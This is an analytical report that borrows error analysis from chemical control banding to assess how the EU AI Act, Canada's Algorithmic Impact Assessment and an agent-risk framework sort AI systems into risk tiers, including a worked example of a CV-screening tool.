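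If the typical error is a factor of two, meaning that about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, *s* is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. In a tenfold band, 24% of cases are misplaced, half of them too high and half too low. The chance of landing in the wrong band rises from 10% for a case in the middle of the band to 50% for a case at the edge.

Narrower bands put more cases in the wrong band. If the designers had split each tenfold band in two, the same estimates would misplace about 46% of cases, although each mistake would matter less.

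The formula assumes that the error is small compared with the band, and overstates the rate when it isn't.

| Typical error | Formula, tenfold band | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 14% | 14% |
| Factor of 2 | 24% | 24% |
| Factor of 3 | 38% | 37% |
| Factor of 5 | 56% | 51% |
| Factor of 10 | 80% | 63% |
| Factor of 100 | 160% | 80% |

The 23% misclassification rate that Rudén and Hansson found is consistent with a typical error of roughly a factor of two, since the European classes for "harmful" and "toxic" by mouth were tenfold and eightfold wide. The differences between users in the ETEAM project correspond to the rows near the bottom of the table, where most cases land in the wrong band.

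The formula also underestimates how many substances are misplaced if many of them have exposure limits at the band edges. Committees tend to set limits at round numbers, and HSE's band edges are round numbers too. Toluene's old British limit of 50 ppm, for example, was exactly on the edge between groups A and B. The highest and lowest bands have only one edge each, which halves their rate of misplacement.

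The formula also assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. If every estimate were too low by exactly a factor of two, 30% of cases would be misplaced, all of them in too mild a band. Some categories also have no underlying scale. A substance is in group E because it may cause cancer or asthma, and a wider band would not keep a factual mistake about that from putting it in the wrong group.

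HSE's tool adds a hazard band and an exposure band, so an error in either can make the score wrong. If both estimates have a typical error of a factor of two and the errors are independent, at least one band is wrong in 42% of cases. In about 3% of cases, one band is too high and the other too low, so the errors cancel, which leaves 39% with the wrong score. Some of these still get the right control, because every score of 1 or less means general ventilation and every score of 4 or more means consulting an expert.

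A designer can trade one kind of error for the other. If the designer doubles every estimate of toxicity before assigning the band, under-classification falls from 12% to about 2.5%, but over-classification rises from 12% to about 33%. More cases are wrong in total, but far fewer of them are dangerous. Brooke's figures for HSE's groups are similarly lopsided, with 2% too mild and 46% too strict.

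### Why the strictest effect pushes errors upward

HSE and NIOSH both assess several kinds of harm and set the band by the most severe one. This is a sensible precaution, since a substance that causes both cancer and mild irritation needs controls for the cancer. But it also means that overestimating a single harm can raise the band, while underestimating one lowers the band only if it is the most severe and no other harm is equally severe.

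Suppose a substance truly belongs in band C for each of NIOSH's nine endpoints, and each endpoint independently has a 12% chance of being banded too high and a 12% chance of being banded too low. The chance that at least one is too high, which would raise the overall band, is 1 − 0.88⁹, or 68%. The overall band is too low only if all nine endpoints are too low, which practically never happens. With three endpoints instead of nine, the overall band has a 32% chance of being too high and about a 0.2% chance of being too low.

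The endpoints for a real substance are seldom so evenly matched. If cancer data put a substance in band E and everything else points to band B, errors about skin irritation don't change its band. The nine results are also unlikely to be fully independent. But the upward push grows with the number of endpoints studied, so well-studied substances tend to land in stricter bands. Missing data have the opposite effect under NIOSH's rules.

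This push toward stricter bands also explains part of NIOSH's high pass rate. A procedure that takes the strictest of several noisy results will seldom produce a band less strict than the exposure limit, even if the individual results are poor. The Korean workplaces, where hazard statements always led to the top band, may be an extreme case of the same effect.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

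HSE's lookup table is a kind of risk matrix, a tool that combines a category of likelihood with a category of severity to give a rating such as low, medium or high. Governments and companies use risk matrices in areas as different as terrorism and road building. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued on mathematical grounds that they can mislead, and found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

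The first complaint is that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give the same rating to risks of very different size. The other complaints are that matrices sometimes give the higher rating to the smaller risk, that their categories can't show where to spend money, and that two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

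Ranking errors are worst when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the cut-off between low and high is 0.5 for both. Risk is frequency multiplied by severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, but gets a medium rating because its severity is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a higher risk of 0.14, but gets a low rating because both values are below the cut-off.

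The same happens for every pair of medium-rated and low-rated hazards on that line, because each medium-rated hazard has a risk below 0.125 and each low-rated one has a risk above it. Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless" because someone who used it to set priorities would always choose wrongly and would do better by tossing a coin.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this failure in real data. They used Canadian estimates of how often donated blood carried each of 12 infections, and rated severity with criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Severity and frequency had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.81), so the conditions for Cox's example were met. The matrix still put the infections in the right order. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than that of any infection rated low.

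The matrix's lack of resolution was obvious, as risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. But it ranked cases wrongly only after the researchers added four artificial cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.2 and 0.5, while a common virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox was right in principle but that the problem was limited in practice. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Their evidence is rather thin, since 12 infections, none with a severe risk, could hardly have exposed many errors.

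Others agree with Cox, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical estimates and probability distributions. HSE chose bands because a workshop owner, unlike engineers at a large company, could not do that kind of analysis.

How far the critique applies to control banding depends on the table's design. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a matrix to agree with the underlying numbers. At a minimum, every case in the top category must carry a greater risk than every case in the bottom one, so a top cell can never share an edge with a bottom cell. HSE's table meets this condition because no cell for general ventilation borders a cell for expert advice.

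The tenfold steps also limit the damage from wrong rankings. Suppose each job lies at a random point, on a logarithmic scale, within both its hazard band and its predictor band. Two jobs with the same score can then differ in risk by a factor of almost 100, which is Cox's point about resolution. If their scores differ by one, the lower-scoring job is riskier about 4% of the time (1 in 24), and by less than a factor of ten. If their scores differ by two or more, the ranking is always right.

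That calculation somewhat favors HSE, because the size categories are so wide that the true spread within a predictor band can exceed tenfold. Firms probably also handle their most toxic substances in the smallest amounts. Hazard and exposure would then be negatively correlated, as in Cox's example, which makes wrong rankings more common.

Cox's complaint about spending applies more to the French Seirich software than to COSHH Essentials, which does not rank jobs. Seirich may rate one job red and another orange, but the ratings don't show whether a cheap fix for the orange job would prevent more harm. Cox's complaint about ambiguous inputs applies to both tools, and the ETEAM results support it more strongly than the blood data support his complaint about ranking.

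## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers

Under the EU AI Act, a system's tier depends mostly on the purpose its maker, called the provider, intends for it. The provider compares that purpose with lawmakers' lists of banned and high-risk uses. A use on neither list carries few duties or none. The provider doesn't have to estimate how many people the system will reach, so the Act resembles a control banding scheme that has hazard bands but no exposure bands.

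| Tier | What puts a system there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of nine practices in Article 5 | Nobody may sell it or use it that way |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use listed in Annex III | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
| Transparency | Chatbots, generated media, emotion recognition and similar cases in Article 50 | People must learn that AI is involved |
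| Minimal risk | Everything else | No duties specific to the system |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the Act's risk levels as a pyramid, but a system can fall into two levels at once. A high-risk hiring tool that chats with applicants must also tell them they are talking to a machine. COSHH Essentials has a similar overlap in group S, which adds gloves to whatever control the airborne hazard requires. General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have a separate tier that depends on computing power.

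### The provider's own description

An AI system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose.

COSHH Essentials also starts from a supplier's description. Unlike a solvent's toxicity, which stays the same when the supplier rewrites the label, an AI system's tier can change because of a new sales brochure. If the same language model summarised news articles in one product and ranked job applicants in another, only the second product would be high-risk.

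In its draft, the Commission tries to stop providers from exploiting this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertising shows the product picking candidates. On this reading, quite a few general chatbots could be high-risk systems unless their makers clearly rule out the listed uses in every document.

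A customer can also become a provider by changing a system's intended purpose. For example, a small employer takes on the provider's duties if it sets up a chatbot to rank job applicants when the maker has clearly excluded hiring. Normally the original maker would have to hand over technical documents and help with compliance. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that duty lapses if the maker clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to meet the heaviest duties without a right to the maker's documents or help.

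Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, doubts that "risk" is the right word for some AI harms, because nobody can calculate their probability or impact. Fry contrasts them with the hazards in European meat inspection, where inspectors can test a carcass for salmonella. No such test exists for how unfair a hiring tool would be across all the employers who might buy it.

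Providers classify a system by looking up its use instead of calculating anything, so the objection affects them more afterwards, when those with high-risk systems must estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Fry also argues that any definition of risk reflects a judgement about whose interests matter. That criticism applies both to the lawmakers who wrote the lists and to the designers of hazard bands.

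### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring, predicting crimes by profiling individuals, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images. The remaining original bans cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, biometric sorting by traits such as race or religion, and police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public spaces. Several bans have exceptions. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live identification to search for missing persons.

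The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider if the provider intends the system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it.

Safeguards therefore help decide an image generator's tier. Two companies could sell equally capable generators, and only the company without effective filters would be breaking the law. HSE's tool never works this way, but the French Seirich software comes closer because it takes existing ventilation into account.

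A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### High risk through product law

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the pre-Omnibus text of the two routes into the high-risk tier. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or is itself such a product. Those laws must also require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

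Lawmakers borrowed this part of the classification from older safety rules, as HSE borrowed its hazard groups from labelling law. This helps manufacturers, who already know which products need an outside assessment. The tier also adopts the judgements in those older rules, which were mostly about physical injury.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects a hand between the closing doors is clearly a safety component, but software that sends the nearest car to reduce waiting times is not, provided that a fault would only make people wait longer.

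A product also no longer qualifies if it needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I where the Act's own requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### High risk through the list in Annex III

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system falls under the annex only if it matches one of the listed uses. In education, for example, software that marks exams matches a listed use, but software that books a school's sports hall does not.

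Annex III treats some technically similar uses differently. Software that rates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud is not, even though both may score the same customers from the same bank records. Pricing life or health insurance for individuals is high-risk, but pricing their car insurance isn't. Annex III defines these boundaries in words, so nobody can measure how close a system is to one, as they can with HSE's band boundaries, such as the boiling point of 150 °C.

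Broadly the same duties apply to all high-risk systems. Before sale, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure the system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system and must monitor the product after sale. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

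These duties are much less specific than HSE's control guidance sheets. A sheet tells a workshop owner where to put an extractor hood, while the provider of an AI exam marker has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. These are technical documents, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development at the time of the update.

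### A tool that sorts job applications

A use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
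- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment that matters to a listed use.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. As in data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

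Suppose a company sells a tool to haulage firms that receive hundreds of applications for each driving job. The tool reads each CV and flags applicants who do not appear to hold a lorry licence.

The company first has to decide whether the tool is an AI system. If applicants tick a box on a web form and the software checks whether it is ticked, the software follows a fixed rule and is probably outside the Act. If a language model searches free-text CVs for evidence of a licence, it infers an answer from its input, and such inference is part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

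The company next checks the tool against Annex III, which includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications". The tool does this, and the Commission's website lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The tool is therefore high-risk unless the exemption applies.

The tool clearly fails two of the conditions, because no recruiter has yet done any work that it could improve, and it does not look for patterns in earlier decisions. It is more likely to meet the condition on narrow procedural tasks. The law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, and the tool turns a CV into a yes or a no. The tool could also meet the condition on preparatory work if a recruiter goes on to read every application.

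But the recruiter may never open the flagged applications. The flag then decides the outcome for those applicants, and it's hard to argue that the tool has no material influence. A model that fails to recognise a foreign licence would reject qualified drivers from abroad without anyone noticing. The legal text makes this case unnecessarily hard, because Article 6(3) can be read either as exempting any system that meets one of the conditions or as also requiring a separate check that the risk is insignificant.

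The company can't get an exemption simply by requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's blog post on the draft guidelines, quotes the Commission as ruling out an exemption based only on adding human involvement. The kind of involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the exemptions are to be read narrowly.

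The last check is whether the tool profiles people. Noting whether someone holds a licence is close to recording a fact, and European data protection authorities accept that simple sorting by known characteristics is not necessarily profiling. If the company adds a feature that predicts an applicant's reliability from gaps in their employment, the tool profiles the applicant by evaluating them and becomes high-risk, whatever else it does.

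| What the tool does | Best available condition | Profiling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies dates, degrees and employers into a standard form | Narrow procedural task | No | Exempt |
| Flags applicants without a lorry licence | Narrow procedural or preparatory task | Probably not | Disputable |
| Ranks applicants by expected performance | None that survives the profiling rule | Yes | High-risk |

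The licence tool is probably high-risk if employers use its flag to discard applications, but there is a reasonable case for exempting it if they use the flag only to decide which CVs to read first. However, the provider has to classify the tool before any employer uses it, based on the provider's own description of its purpose.

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, an Irish law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, concludes that the exemption "offers limited relief" to employers. Tools with a purely logistical, informational or retrospective function are the most likely to qualify. Modulos, which sells compliance software, reports the same pattern in education, where the draft presumes profiling in systems that follow a learner's progress.

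Splitting a product into small parts will not do much to avoid high-risk status either. Freshfields reports that the draft extends this status to AI agents that work together through connected actions, and exempts only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. If one agent extracts the licence data and another ranks the applicants, the extraction agent is hard to exempt on its own.

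### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 covers situations in which AI could mislead people. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

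All remaining AI systems are minimal risk. The companies involved still have a general duty on AI literacy under Article 4, but the Omnibus softened it. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee any particular level.

According to Modulos, the draft guidelines call Annex III "an exhaustive list", so a use that nobody foresaw is minimal risk until somebody amends the list, however harmful it may be. This is a low default band, like the one HSE's web tool gave to substances without hazard statements. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its reasons and register the system, but a provider that concludes its product is not on the list at all need not tell anyone.

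The Commission's broad reading of intended purpose gives some protection against this, and other laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection apply to systems in every tier. But neither gives regulators a record of which unlisted systems are on the market.

### How scale enters the scheme

Under Article 6, a CV-ranking tool would be high-risk whether a bakery used it for a dozen applications a year or a supermarket chain used it for a million. The number of applicants who might be treated unfairly does not affect the classification. In HSE's scheme, by contrast, the amount of a powder can decide which control a firm needs.

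Article 7 lists 11 factors that the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III. They include how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, how severe the harm could be, whether it could affect many people, how far people depend on the result, and whether the result can be reversed. The new use must also be at least as risky as those already on the list and fall within one of the eight existing areas. Lawmakers would have to change the Act to add a ninth area.

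The Commission reviews the list every year. An amendment enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

There are reasons to leave scale of use out of individual classifications. A provider rarely knows how many customers it will have, and a fixed cut-off would give growing companies a reason to stay below it. A rejected applicant also suffers the same harm whether or not there are many others. But the omission means that a supplier prepares the same file whether its customer is a bakery or a supermarket, and that the provider of a system outside Annex III has no extra duties when the system is very widely used.

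The Omnibus introduced a size threshold that helps decide who supervises an AI system but does not affect the system's tier. The Commission's AI Office now oversees AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

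As a rough illustration, a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice would need 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 290,000 days, to reach the threshold. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would reach it in about 29 days.

Training computation is much easier to establish than intended purpose, since the provider can count it from its own records, but it still requires some judgement. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, as well as the main training run, so a model close to the threshold may exceed it because of work done before or after the main run.

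The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may include a substantiated argument that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier, but the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a decision to designate the model.

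The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. So a model's reach can affect its classification, unlike the CV-ranking tool's.

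A provider in this tier must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply to the model. Another company that builds a hiring tool on it still classifies that tool under Article 6.

The classification here starts with a high estimate, which evidence can lower. The French nanomaterial tool treats unstudied particles similarly, but its user starts high because data are missing, while the model's provider starts high because of a measurement widely regarded as a proxy for capability. How well that measurement tracks capability depends on training methods, which keep changing, and the Commission can update the threshold by delegated act.

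### Who checks the provider's answer

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. For most uses in Annex III, they also assess for themselves whether the system meets the requirements. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has followed harmonised standards in full.

A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and hand it over if an authority asks. It must also register the system in an EU database. Since the Omnibus, the provider still has to state there which condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise the grounds. Anyone who looks up the lorry-licence tool would learn that its maker thinks it performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. Lawmakers argued that the change reduced paperwork without lowering protection, because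 authorities can still request the full assessment. That defence is reasonable for authorities, but journalists, researchers and rejected applicants have no right to request the assessment.

Under Article 80, an authority with good reason to think that a provider has wrongly claimed an exemption can evaluate the system and reclassify it as high-risk. The provider must then bring the system into compliance by a deadline. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. The general maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An honest mistake costs a provider much less if it corrects the mistake in time, so providers risk fairly little money by making a doubtful claim.

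Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a similar tool from a software company that licenses OpenAI's model. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

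### The rules in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the Omnibus, which lawmakers signed on 8 July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
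| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; machine-readable marking for generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a provider has put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the provider significantly changes the design. Selling a single unit before that date extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A CV-ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, while a competitor's identical product launched a month later would have to comply. Providers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

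The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will probably still matter a great deal, because national authorities have little else to work from. At 451 numbered paragraphs, the draft is long for guidance on a lookup.

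### How often the answer is unclear

The best-known test of the tiers used drafts of the Act that were still under negotiation. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, sorted 106 AI systems used in companies. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15%.

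*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) applied the original 2021 proposal for the Act to a German database of AI products and projects, with help from experts in law and computer science. The researchers found that about 30% of the systems would be subject to regulation, but that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. They cautioned that the database was not representative.

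Both results are now mainly of historical interest because lawmakers have since rewritten the list of uses, added the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3) and redefined safety components. Some of these changes should have settled cases that were unclear in 2023, and the Commission's examples should settle more. The lorry-licence tool suggests that the exemption has also created new unclear cases.

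The share of unclear cases is not an error rate, and it doesn't measure disagreement between users, as the ETEAM project did. As a crude estimate, if two companies each decided appliedAI's unclear cases by tossing a coin, they would disagree on about half of them, or 20% of all 106 systems. Real companies would probably disagree less, because both save money by choosing the lower tier. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the tier was right, so a test of consistency among providers would also need to compare their answers with those of assessors who gain nothing from the result.

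## AI schemes that tier by score or by capability

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by checking their use against lists. Two other schemes assess the system itself, which brings them closer to control banding. The Canadian government scores each system with a questionnaire and assigns duties according to the range the score falls in. The companies that build the most advanced models test what each model can do and add safeguards once it passes a threshold.

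### Canada's questionnaire

Federal institutions in Canada must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or help make an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to pay a benefit. The rule has applied to new systems since April 2020, and *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing ones. The rule covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, which may include AI agents, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

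The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes, has 65 questions about risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how long those effects last. The system's level, one of four, depends on its total score as a percentage of 169. Each level has its own list of measures in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The measures below come from its April 2023 text.

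| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may take the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0 to 25% | None | The system | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26 to 50% | At least one expert | The system | No special approval |
| III, high | 51 to 75% | At least one expert | A human | The institution's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76 to 100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

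Staff training also increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. From Level II upwards, the institution can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of commissioning a review. These measures are more concrete than the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, and a manager could check most of them with a checklist.

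The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The current guide still lists the type of review and the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

### How a deduction changes the level

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the institution consulted, how it checks its data, how people can appeal and how it protects privacy. The institution may deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, which means at least 62.

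In an assessment published by Public Services and Procurement Canada, the deduction lowered the risk score from 54 to 46, because it removes 15% of the score (54 × 0.85 = 45.9) rather than 15 percentage points.

Suppose a department builds a system to screen disability benefit applications, and the system scores 90 points for risk. The table shows it with a slightly less risky system and a considerably riskier one.

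| Risk score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| 90 | 61 | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |
| 105 | 62 | 89.25 | 52.8% | III |

If a system has 61 mitigation points, an official has to make every final decision and the deputy head has to approve the system, but with 62 it earns the deduction and may refuse an application by itself. The extra point could come from any of the 41 questions. A department could earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points.

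The deduction is defensible because good safeguards lower risk and the prospect of a lower level gives departments a reason to build them early. But it takes more points off higher-risk systems. Qualifying systems that score from 129 to 149, about half of the Level IV range, drop to Level III. At the bottom of the scale, only scores from 44 to 49 drop from Level II to Level I.

A firm can't lower the control that HSE's tool recommends by describing the equipment it already has. In the Canadian scheme, only the safeguards that the department itself reports in the questionnaire can lower the level, not the measures that follow from it.

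Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. The guide defines the levels in whole percentages but doesn't explain how to round, so a score of 86 (50.9%) could belong to Level II or Level III.

### What the published assessments show

Departments must publish their final results, so in principle anyone can see how many systems are at each level. The World Privacy Forum (2024), an American non-profit, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems in the immigration department. There seems to be no published count of how many were assigned to each level.

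Two results illustrate what such a count could show. Both appear to use an earlier version of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool, which had a maximum of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. In a Government of Canada assessment, a model that helps officers choose which employment insurance claims to review scored 30 risk points, or 24%, just below Level II. The procurement department's system scored 37 for mitigation, the lowest whole number that earned the deduction on the old scale. The deduction lowered its risk score from 43% to 37%, which is still in Level II.

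Two cases aren't enough to show that departments aim for the cut-offs. A cluster of scores just under 26% or 51%, or of mitigation scores just over 80%, would be a much stronger sign. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a 2026 study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives. A department that wants its system running has an obvious incentive to aim for a lower tier.

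The rule for missing information also lowers scores. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the department must choose the answer with the fewest points, a low default like the one in HSE's web tool. The impact questions are worth 2.6 points each on average, so four unknown answers could lower a score by about ten points, for example from 94 (Level III) to 84 (Level II).

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The second assessment should fill many of the gaps, but not those that nobody has investigated. A department that never studied how its system performs for disabled applicants would get the benefit of the doubt both times.

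### Adding up points or taking the worst one

Canada's total score lets mild answers offset severe ones. HSE prevents this by using the most severe hazard statement. In Canada's scheme, a system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, which does not require a human to make the final decision, even though every answer about the system's effects on people was the worst available.

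Few real systems would have such a profile, because a system with serious effects on people nearly always uses personal data, which adds points in another area. But the example shows that the levels have two definitions that can conflict. The directive describes Level IV as decisions whose effects are often irreversible, while in the questionnaire reversibility is one factor among many.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, into risk tiers. Users rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, such as how much it can do without approval, how sensitive its data are and whether its actions can be undone. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. Each tier has its own controls.

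| Tier | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Standard | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | Enhanced | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Rigorous | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

Liu and colleagues rated seven typical kinds of agent and put four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code was in Tier 2, because it keeps data from the current session and may have access to confidential files. An agent must score 1 on all twelve features to reach Tier 1, so that tier may be nearly empty in practice.

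The scheme also calculates an average score, which Liu and colleagues say helps to separate low from medium risk. But the average can't change any result under their rules. An agent in Tier 1 has an average of exactly 1, and any agent with an average of 1.5 or more has at least one feature scored above 1, which already excludes it from Tier 1.

Liu and colleagues defend the strict rule on the grounds that no number of harmless features should offset one dangerous feature. That seems right when the ratings are correct, but they acknowledge that ratings vary between users. If a user had an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving each of the twelve features a 3, 46% of agents that belonged in a lower tier would end up in the highest. The strictest-effect rule causes the same upward push in chemical banding.

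### Capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels

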